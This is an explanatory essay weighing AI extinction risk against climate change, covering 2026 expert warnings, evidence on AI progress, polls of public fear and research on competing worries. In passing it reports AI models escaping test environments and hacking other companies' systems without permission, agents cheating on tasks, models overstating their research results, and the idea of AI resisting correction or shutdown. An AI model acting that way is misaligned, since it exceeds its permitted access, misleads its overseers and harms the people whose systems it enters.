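Hendrycks kept the statement short because people might object to small details in a longer one. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) adds that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction. It is good evidence that leading researchers took extinction by AI seriously in 2023, but a funder could not use it to estimate how much harm a year's delay would do.

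### The objection that present harms matter more

The editors of *Nature* replied within weeks that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. They called stories about extinction fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, which draws the audience's attention away from the real issues. They also suspected that technology firms benefit when people imagine AI as an all-powerful machine, because this attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. (In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in an experiment and did not confirm it.)

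In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) applies a rule from risk management to AI: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price is a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true figure was about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests that the risk should be, as a very crude upper limit, no higher than that of commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

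By this rule, the burden of proof is heavier for people who dismiss the risk, because they have to be extremely sure that it is negligible. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure. He also considers the objection that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop any project by imagining a big enough disaster. He thinks this worry is reasonable in general but irrelevant here, because AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. He also sees no reason why governments could not deal with present and future harms together.

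Price is right that the editors dismissed the risk too quickly. But his rule only determines whether a risk deserves attention, and a funder also needs to know how much. A one in ten million chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 800 expected deaths, fewer than occur on the world's roads in a day, while a one in ten chance amounts to 800 million. Both meet Price's standard for attention, at least for someone who also counts future generations, but they would justify very different budgets. The worst cases of climate change would also deserve attention under his rule, so it cannot rank them against AI.

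### The warnings of September 2026

By January 2026, Amodei thought that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had been exaggerated, but that people had since become too enthusiastic about AI's opportunities and were ignoring real threats (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

In July an AI model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. Anthropic and Meta soon admitted that their own systems had also carried out hacks. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace the development of automated AI.

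Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI smarter than even the cleverest people) and "gambling with our lives". In a post quoted in LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown amid warnings technology* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

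The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. MyJoyOnline's *Anthropic safety researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that he called the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon be able to improve itself.

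In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, supported him.

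The three men's warnings differ in scale and timing. Coxon and Hubinger warned of extinction within about four and ten years respectively. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's most immediate warning was that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be very serious, but well short of ten trillion dollars, one proposed threshold for a global catastrophe. A reader who remembers "six months" from one headline and "kill all humans" from another could easily combine them into a forecast that none of the three made.

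Amodei also refused to give a probability of catastrophe. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could Threaten Humanity*, he told CNN that a single number makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on what companies and governments do. He repeated the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to a bare percentage, but a funder still has to estimate how likely companies and governments are to make bad choices and how much its money could reduce the danger.

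Hubinger works on the problem every day and has probably seen models and test results that outsiders have not, but his 10 per cent estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody has a record of correct extinction forecasts against which to check it. Coxon gave up a job at a leading company, which suggests that he is sincere. His experience in training models qualifies him better to judge how fast they improve than whether they would kill anyone. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* quotes Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, making this point more rudely by comparing Coxon to an air-conditioning repairman answering questions about climate change.

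Money could bias people on either side, so it is more useful to look at the argument itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy. Jensen Huang, who has called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense", heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need.

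### The argument for a short window

The argument for treating AI as an emergency has four premises. AI capabilities are rising fast. AI has begun to speed up AI research, so capabilities may soon rise even faster. Safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. And some mistakes with very capable systems would be permanent, so nobody could learn from them and try again. If all four premises are true, people have little time to build safeguards before they need them, and delay could eliminate most of the safeguards' benefit.

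The argument also assumes that people would use the extra time well. Amodei thinks they would. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes him as writing that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers spent them on alignment. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong. If future systems work very differently, some of those lessons will not apply, and an extra year would reduce the risk less.

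### How fast AI is improving

The rise in capabilities is the easiest premise to support. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, did about as badly as the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

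This record is a reason to be cautious about long-range forecasts. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published an expert panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If they underestimate AI progress as much as they did on recent questions, the true date is earlier, but nobody can say by how many years, because the recent questions were about test scores rather than occupations.

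Tests can also overstate what models can do. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Capabilities are certainly rising fast, but a model that scores very well on tests may still do mediocre work in a real job.

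### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence on research is mixed, partly because the companies measure different things. OpenAI, which counts completed tasks, estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its AI agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

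In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Less than two months later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported. Either the situation changed quickly or people at the company disagree about what counts as a significant speed-up.

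Both companies' reports could be accurate. If AI instantly and flawlessly did the tasks that fill 46 per cent of researchers' time, the other 54 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 divided by 0.54). The real gain is presumably smaller, because OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, and experiments have to wait for computing power.

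Coming up with new ideas seems harder for AI than carrying out tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one, designed by humans, that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent, and both overstated their results.

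AI is therefore doing a growing share of the work, but the published figures do not show the runaway acceleration that Hubinger fears. The argument for a short window does not depend on that acceleration. At a steady pace, dangerous systems would arrive later, but safeguards could still come too late if they improve more slowly than the models.

### Whether safeguards are keeping up

Much of the evidence that safeguards lag comes from the companies, which have commercial reasons to claim that they don't. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything despite knowing 'AI could kill all humans'* describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its Claude models reached the internet from testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic then found that it was struggling to check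 new testing environments as fast as it created them, and it froze and rebuilt part of that infrastructure.

Anthropic explained the July incidents by saying that it had deliberately switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests and that some of the environments were badly configured. This makes the incidents less alarming as evidence about alignment, but carelessness under time pressure is one way safeguards fall behind.

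Other results suggest that, with effort, companies can make models behave much better as the models become more capable. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rate is less reassuring for a system that runs millions of times, or one that can tell when it is being tested.

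### Mistakes that nobody could undo

For extinction, the fourth premise is true by definition. The open question is whether an AI system could cause a disaster before people could stop it. A program that copies itself onto thousands of hijacked computers is hard to remove, and nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. Permanence can also develop more slowly. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who argue that early decisions about a technology can heavily constrain later ones.

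So far people have been able to recover from AI incidents. After those of summer 2026, the companies investigated, published reports and changed their procedures, which is how other industries became safer. Optimists can expect engineers to keep learning from many small accidents how to avoid a large one. Pessimists will reply that this method works only while the systems are too weak to resist correction, and that people might not recover from the first failure of a much stronger system. The disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet, so evidence about today's systems cannot settle it.

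### Why experts disagree

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same division among people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field cites one researcher who puts it at 99 per cent and another who puts it below 1 per cent.) Field surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers about nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

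Someone who sees AI as a tool can accept that it is improving very fast and that safeguards are poor, yet deny that there is little time to act, because they think nearly every mistake could be reversed by switching the AI off. This may explain why more evidence of AI's rapid progress persuades so few sceptics. Participants in Field's study also read a short article, which in most cases warned about advanced technology, and they hardly changed their minds.

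Field suspects many sceptics do not know the arguments. Only 21 per cent of participants knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that continuing to run and acquiring resources would help AI systems achieve very different goals, and 63 per cent had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it were less likely to say the risks are overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers), and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

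The sample limits the survey's conclusions. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The answers also predate the events of 2026. Of those surveyed, 42 per cent agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, and some have probably reconsidered.

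Experts agreed more about what to do. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 per cent thought people overstate them. This is roughly Price's position that a risk can deserve attention even from people who think it unlikely.

### Which warnings move the public

Some campaigners who believe there is little time to act on AI have tested whether talk of extinction wins the public support they need. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans three messages about AI on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely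 to act, for example by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it did worst in every group.

They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger nobody has experienced. They admit that they have not tested these explanations for AI, but they do have some evidence from internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but that peak was far below the later peaks in searches about suicides linked to AI chatbots.

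The researchers have a stake in the result because they want people to demand stricter rules for AI, and they work for organisations that try to influence the public or policymakers: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They consider extinction a real possibility and do not want to play it down. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and audits that also reduce the risk of extinction, though they concede that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

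The method only ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether any of them works. Participants had to pick a least compelling message even if all four had moved them, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health. The test also took place in October 2025, nine months before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers. Losing control of AI was an abstract idea for most people then, so the same messages might do better now.

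## How do people rank threats when several feel urgent?

The October 2025 message test compared fears about AI only with one another. Other pollsters have put AI and climate change on the same list, and which one ranks higher depends heavily on the question.

### Are Americans more afraid of AI than of climate change?

Every year Chapman University asks Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list of possible dangers. In spring 2026 it surveyed just over 1,200 people. Corrupt government officials came first, at 61.1 per cent, as they do nearly every year. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9 per cent, and AI hurting the economy was also in the top ten, at 49.7 per cent. Climate change ranked lower, so Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*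 reported that Americans are more afraid of AI than of climate change.

The survey ranks some fears about AI above climate change and others below it. Climate change comes just ahead of AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships. A journalist who compared climate change with job losses could have used the same data to write the opposite headline, that people fear climate change more than AI. The survey's margin of error is 3.79 percentage points, so the order of the third to tenth fears is, as Popular Science puts it, a toss-up.

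AI entered the top ten fears in Chapman University's survey for the first time in 2026, but this is weak evidence that fear of AI has grown. The AI items that reached the top ten, on politics and the economy, appear to be new, so there are probably no earlier results to compare them with. Chapman had asked about AI before, although Popular Science calls 2026 the first year it did. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) both included an item on AI replacing people in the workforce.

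Chapman's ranking also measures how many people share a fear rather than how strongly they feel it, according to Joyful Public Speaking (2025), a blog that follows the survey. The blog explains that people rate each fear separately on four levels, from "not afraid" to "very afraid", and Chapman ranks the fears by how many people chose one of the top two levels.

Two accurate polls of the same people can rank threats differently if one asks what they are afraid of and the other asks for their top concerns. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 70 are afraid of climate change but only 10 count it among their three biggest worries, while 50 are afraid of AI and 20 put it in their top three. Climate change will rank above AI in the first poll and below it in the second.

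### Top concerns and government priorities

The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Japan, India and Nigeria, about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included the development of AI, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The article lists AI alongside inflation, war and climate change as things that worry the world.

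The words "for the next five years" probably raise AI's ranking. Someone who expects AI to take office jobs by 2030, and the worst of climate change to arrive after 2050, could consider climate change the bigger problem and still leave it out of their answer. Respondents also had very different dangers in mind, including lost jobs, misuse by criminals and AI that "takes control". A poll that counts all of these as concern about AI cannot show how many people are thinking of a global catastrophe.

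Rankings also depend on how many answers people may give. In late May and early June, Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026) asked 22,032 adults in 30 countries to choose the three most worrying topics in their own country. Crime and inflation led with 32 per cent each, followed by unemployment, poverty and corruption. Neither AI nor climate change made the top five, so fewer than 29 per cent can have chosen either one. Around the same time, 53 per cent of British adults called climate change and the environment an important issue facing the country, according to the UK's statistics office (ONS, 2026). That survey covered one country instead of 30, but its format explains part of the gap. Its eight most common answers add up to 515 per cent, so the average person named more than five issues. With only three choices, many people who named climate change would presumably have dropped it in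 favour of the cost of living, which 88 per cent mentioned.

AI and climate change rank even lower when people are asked an open question about their country's biggest problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that adults in 107 countries and areas most often named the economy, work, governance and safety. People tend to answer such questions from daily life, and few have encountered a rogue AI agent or seen an ice sheet retreat.

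Concern about climate change is nevertheless very high in absolute terms. Three in four adults worldwide call it a very or somewhat serious threat to their country, the highest share since the World Risk Poll began asking, according to *The hidden consensus on climate change* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026). A year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) described climate change as mostly a secondary concern in the 25 countries it surveyed, where a median of 72 per cent saw false information online as a major threat. These results are compatible because climate change can worry more people than ever and still rank behind several other threats that worry even more people.

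In many rich countries, people who see climate change as a very serious threat greatly underestimate how many of their fellow citizens agree. In ten countries, the gap exceeds 30 percentage points. People who think hardly anyone else cares have less reason to raise the subject with a politician, so public debate may make the concern look less widespread than it is.

A third kind of question is about what the government should treat as important. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted it to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. Because people could rate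 every goal as very important, the answers do not show what they would give up to keep AI under control.

Questions about priorities also measure more than fear, because a sensible answer depends on whether the government can do anything and whether it is already doing enough. Someone might fear climate change more than AI but want the next law to be about AI, because climate change already has treaties, ministries and subsidies. That person would be judging neglectedness, or how few resources a problem receives relative to its size, which is closer to what a funder needs than a list of fears.

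### How many people expect AI to end humanity

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, days after prominent AI researchers had warned of extinction. In response to questions about AI alone, 17 per cent said that advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The 63 per cent in the headlines is the sum of these three groups.

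The firm put the same question to more than two thousand people in each of five other countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was between 55 and 65 per cent in all six, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll. On average, 12 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a stronger view than that of Hubinger, who put the chance at more than 10 per cent. Irtafax adds that these figures reflect public fears and are not a scientific estimate of the danger.

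Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults on 24–27 September and found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73 per cent is not directly comparable with *Politico*'s 63 per cent, because Quinnipiac asked about concern instead of risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sensibly be concerned but would probably not call the risk moderate. The words "could potentially" also make it easier to agree.

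In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Most of the September warnings, however, concerned systems that escape human control. Many Americans seem to have concluded from those warnings that AI is dangerous, and then assumed the danger was the one they found easiest to believe.

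The wording also affected what people wanted companies to do. *Politico*'s poll offered two options, and 48 per cent chose pausing development while 31 per cent chose continuing it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, while only 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. A campaigner who cites the 48 per cent as support for a halt is probably counting many people who would have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

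In a poll taken before the September warnings, voters who expected AI to end humanity were only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes the poll, a survey of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine *The Argument*. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters held the belief and did not name the issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else.

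Many of these voters may not have meant it, since saying "likely" to a pollster takes no effort and few people have thought about the question before being asked. Others may expect extinction only in the distant future. Some feel powerless, and for them AI can be frightening without seeming urgent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press interviewed him about AI and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

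### The finite pool of worry

Governments and campaigners who want attention for one threat often fear that alarm about another will take it away. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber popularised the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Weber's early evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics after a forecast of bad weather, though the political situation had not changed.

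If the hypothesis is right, warnings about AI should lower concern about climate change even if they contain nothing about the climate. This would matter most to climate campaigners, who have to keep people concerned about a decades-old problem as new ones appear.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of a death. Readers then gave higher estimates of how often people die from many other causes, including causes unrelated to the story. Johnson and Tversky concluded that a bad mood caused by one risk makes other risks seem greater too, which psychologists call affect generalisation. On this view, a frightening article about AI would also make the reader slightly more worried about floods.

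The two hypotheses are hard to test with ordinary polls. Anxious people tend to worry about everything, so a survey taken at one moment will usually show that those who fear AI also fear climate change, even if each new worry does displace an old one. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to detect that displacement. A poll that allows only three answers also creates a finite pool by design. If more people choose inflation, fewer choices are left for everything else, even if people are just as worried about those other issues as before.

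The best support for a finite pool of worry comes from economic crises. Sem Duijndam and Pieter van Beukering (2021) analysed European surveys from 2008 to 2017, a period that began with a financial crisis and mass unemployment, and found that concern about climate change tended to be lower when unemployment was high. The hypothesis predicts this, but there are other explanations. People who have lost their jobs may decide that their country cannot afford climate policy for now, and wanting less of it is more comfortable if they think the problem is less serious. Newspapers also write less about the climate during a recession. Either could lower concern even if there were no limit on how much a person can worry.

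The COVID-19 pandemic provided a stronger test, because a frightening new threat reached almost everyone within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after the first wave of deaths and a national lockdown. Respondents' concern about climate change had hardly diminished, and they rated climate change as a bigger threat than the virus. Thea Gregersen and colleagues (2022) studied survey answers from 7,998 Norwegians and likewise found little sign that worry about the virus had reduced worry about the climate.

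Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention. During the pandemic, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. If anything, worry about climate change rose along with worry about the pandemic, as affect generalisation predicts. They concluded that people have a finite pool of attention, but found no such limit on worry.

The distinction between attention and worry makes sense because attention takes time and worry does not need to. Someone who reads about a virus for an hour cannot spend that hour reading about glaciers, but can still say a week later that melting glaciers are a serious problem. Climate campaigners may therefore lose front-page coverage to a new threat, and with it some donations and some of the pressure on politicians, even if polls show that the public is as concerned as before.

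However, the pandemic may be a special case. Many people expected it to end, so it may have interrupted their interest in climate change without replacing it. Commentators also often linked the two, for example by pointing to clean air over empty cities. A threat that lasted for decades and was unrelated to the climate might compete more with climate change for people's attention.

Holder's *Public concern over climate change remains high, despite growing fear of conflict* reports on a survey of 13,000 people in Europe, the Americas, the Middle East and Africa, in which concern about climate change stayed strong while anxiety about war grew. The result is consistent with the pandemic studies, though national averages could hide some people whose concern about climate change fell as their anxiety about war grew.

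### Is AI displacing climate change?

Chapman's lists included the same items on both threats in 2024 and 2025, which allows a rough check. The share of Americans afraid of AI replacing workers rose from 46.8 to 49.2 per cent, and the share afraid of climate change affecting the place where they live rose from 38.4 to 41.5 per cent. If people had a finite pool of worry, one share should have fallen as the other rose. The figures show no such displacement, but a small one could easily have gone undetected, because both changes are smaller than the margin of error. Both changes also came before the AI incidents of summer 2026.

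People also connect AI with climate change much more than they connected the virus with it. The data centres that run AI models need large amounts of electricity and often water. In a September 2026 Associated Press poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. About four in ten Republicans were that concerned. For a voter who opposes a new data centre because of its emissions, worry about AI is partly worry about the climate, so there is little reason to expect one to displace the other.

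An experiment could answer this question better than any of these trends. Researchers would show a random half of their participants warnings about AI, show the other half something neutral, and then ask everyone about climate change. No published experiment appears to have done this. It would be cheap, and researchers could follow Sisco and colleagues in measuring attention as well as worry. They might offer participants a choice of articles to read, or ask them to divide a fixed donation between an AI charity and a climate charity. The donation would show whether people who say they still worry about the climate also act on that worry when money is limited.

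### Do warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms?

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on AI risks alone, to test the claim by *Nature*'s editors and other critics that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and false information. The claim is a special case of the finite pool of worry, in which concern about existential risk would reduce concern about present harms.

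*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then gave their views on a range of possible harms, some catastrophic and some already happening.

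The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results contradict the critics' claim that such headlines distract people from immediate harms, even though participants were asked right after reading, when any distraction should have been easiest to detect.

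With so many participants, a large distraction effect would have been hard to miss. If the three experiments were the same size and each split people evenly among the three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. Comparing two groups of that size will usually detect a shift of a little over a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers). Any one experiment could have missed a smaller distraction effect, but an effect that small would hardly justify the critics' alarm.

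The critics can still defend a version of their claim. Many of them worry less about the public than about journalists, funders and officials, whose time and budgets are limited. An afternoon at a summit on extinction leaves a minister less time to deal with biased hiring software, even if the minister is still concerned about bias. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so their results don't rule out a slow shift in what newspapers cover or foundations pay for. Sisco and colleagues found that attention is limited even when worry is not, which makes such a shift quite plausible.

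It would also be a mistake to use this study as evidence about climate change, because it compares risks of AI only with one another. Worry about one AI risk may be unusually likely to increase worry about another. A headline about AI destroying humanity also reminds readers that AI exists and that companies control it badly, which is relevant to discrimination by AI but not to climate change. Together with the pandemic studies, the experiments make it unlikely that fear of AI will lower worry about climate change by much, but they don't show whether it will reduce the time and money people give to climate change.

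### The pull of a short deadline

Besides worry, a nearer deadline may lead people to favour one threat over another. Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee (2018) identified the "mere urgency effect", a tendency to choose a task that will soon expire over a more valuable one that will not, even when the deadline makes no practical difference.

People often have good reasons to do the expiring task first: it may be easier, its reward may be more certain, or they may plan to do the other one afterwards. Zhu and colleagues designed five experiments to exclude such reasons. In a typical version, participants chose between two similar tasks, one of which paid more. Both tasks stayed available for a long time for some participants, while for others the worse-paid task expired much sooner but still left ample time to finish it. The expiry date changed neither the work nor the pay, so a person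 who wanted the larger reward should have ignored it. Yet more people chose the worse-paid task when it expired sooner.

The effect was stronger among people who described themselves as busy. It weakened when the researchers drew people's attention to the rewards as they were choosing. This suggests that a short deadline makes people think about time and forget to compare what the two tasks are worth.

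Amodei's September warning included a period of six to twelve months, while UNEP's estimate that every five years of delay on climate change adds 0.1°C of warming has no deadline. If the mere urgency effect extends to public policy, Amodei's warning will attract more effort than UNEP's estimate, regardless of which problem matters more. The effect could also explain part of the appeal of the 2030 climate deadline, and why campaigners find it hard to replace.

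But the experiments differ from public policy in important ways. Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the deadline irrelevant. With a global risk, a short deadline may indicate how long a measure will keep working, and a funder may be right to respond to it. Participants also knew exactly what each task paid. Nobody knows how much harm a new AI law or a tonne of avoided carbon dioxide will prevent, so a choice that looks biased may reflect a different guess about the benefits. Finally, participants chose for themselves within minutes, for small rewards, while a foundation's board can take months and ask for advice. Deliberation might remove the effect, though a busy board resembles the participants in whom it was strongest.

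The polls do not settle the question either. Voters put the cost of living far ahead of extinction, which may reflect the mere urgency effect, since rent is due every month. But being unable to pay the rent is also a serious harm, and voters may think politicians can do more about prices than about superintelligence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary a public risk's deadline while keeping its size and the available remedy the same.

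Suppose a foundation has time for only one of two projects. It can comment on a draft AI regulation before the consultation closes on Friday, or it can start a campaign for better electricity grids, which could begin at any time this year and which its staff expect to do more good. The mere urgency effect would push the staff towards commenting on the regulation. If the effect works among funders as it did in the experiments, writing down what each project would achieve before looking at the dates should help counter it.

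## Do several crises at once shorten the time left to act?

Many scholars and officials call the present situation a polycrisis, meaning several global crises that are causally linked and together do more harm than they would separately. Because one crisis often makes another worse, they think it is a mistake to treat AI and climate change as separate problems, as foundations usually do when they compare programmes on the two.

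Some people argue that humanity has less time to act than it would seem from looking at each crisis alone. They reason that today's crises are causally linked, and that these links make the crises more likely or more harmful. The links would also weaken the capacity to respond, since a government busy with a war has less money and attention for the next pandemic.

"Less time" can mean that some catastrophe will probably happen sooner, or that measures that would work today will stop working sooner. These two claims need to be checked separately.

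### How a crisis spreads from one system to another

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) gives an influential account of how crises are linked. It starts with a single system, such as banking or the food supply. Slow processes, called stresses, build up in the system over years or decades and weaken whatever normally steadies it after a shock. Then a trigger, an event lasting days or months, pushes the system out of its usual state.

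They picture the system as a ball in a bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a push that would once have only made the ball wobble now knocks it out. The crisis lasts until the ball settles again, either in the old bowl or in a new one, which may be better or worse. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, banks had spent years trading opaque securities based on overvalued houses and tying their finances to one another's. The collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers triggered the crisis, but on this model it would have done less damage without those earlier stresses.

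Crises can spread between systems in several ways. Two systems may share a stress, as when an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. A crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another. Two crises may also keep making each other worse.

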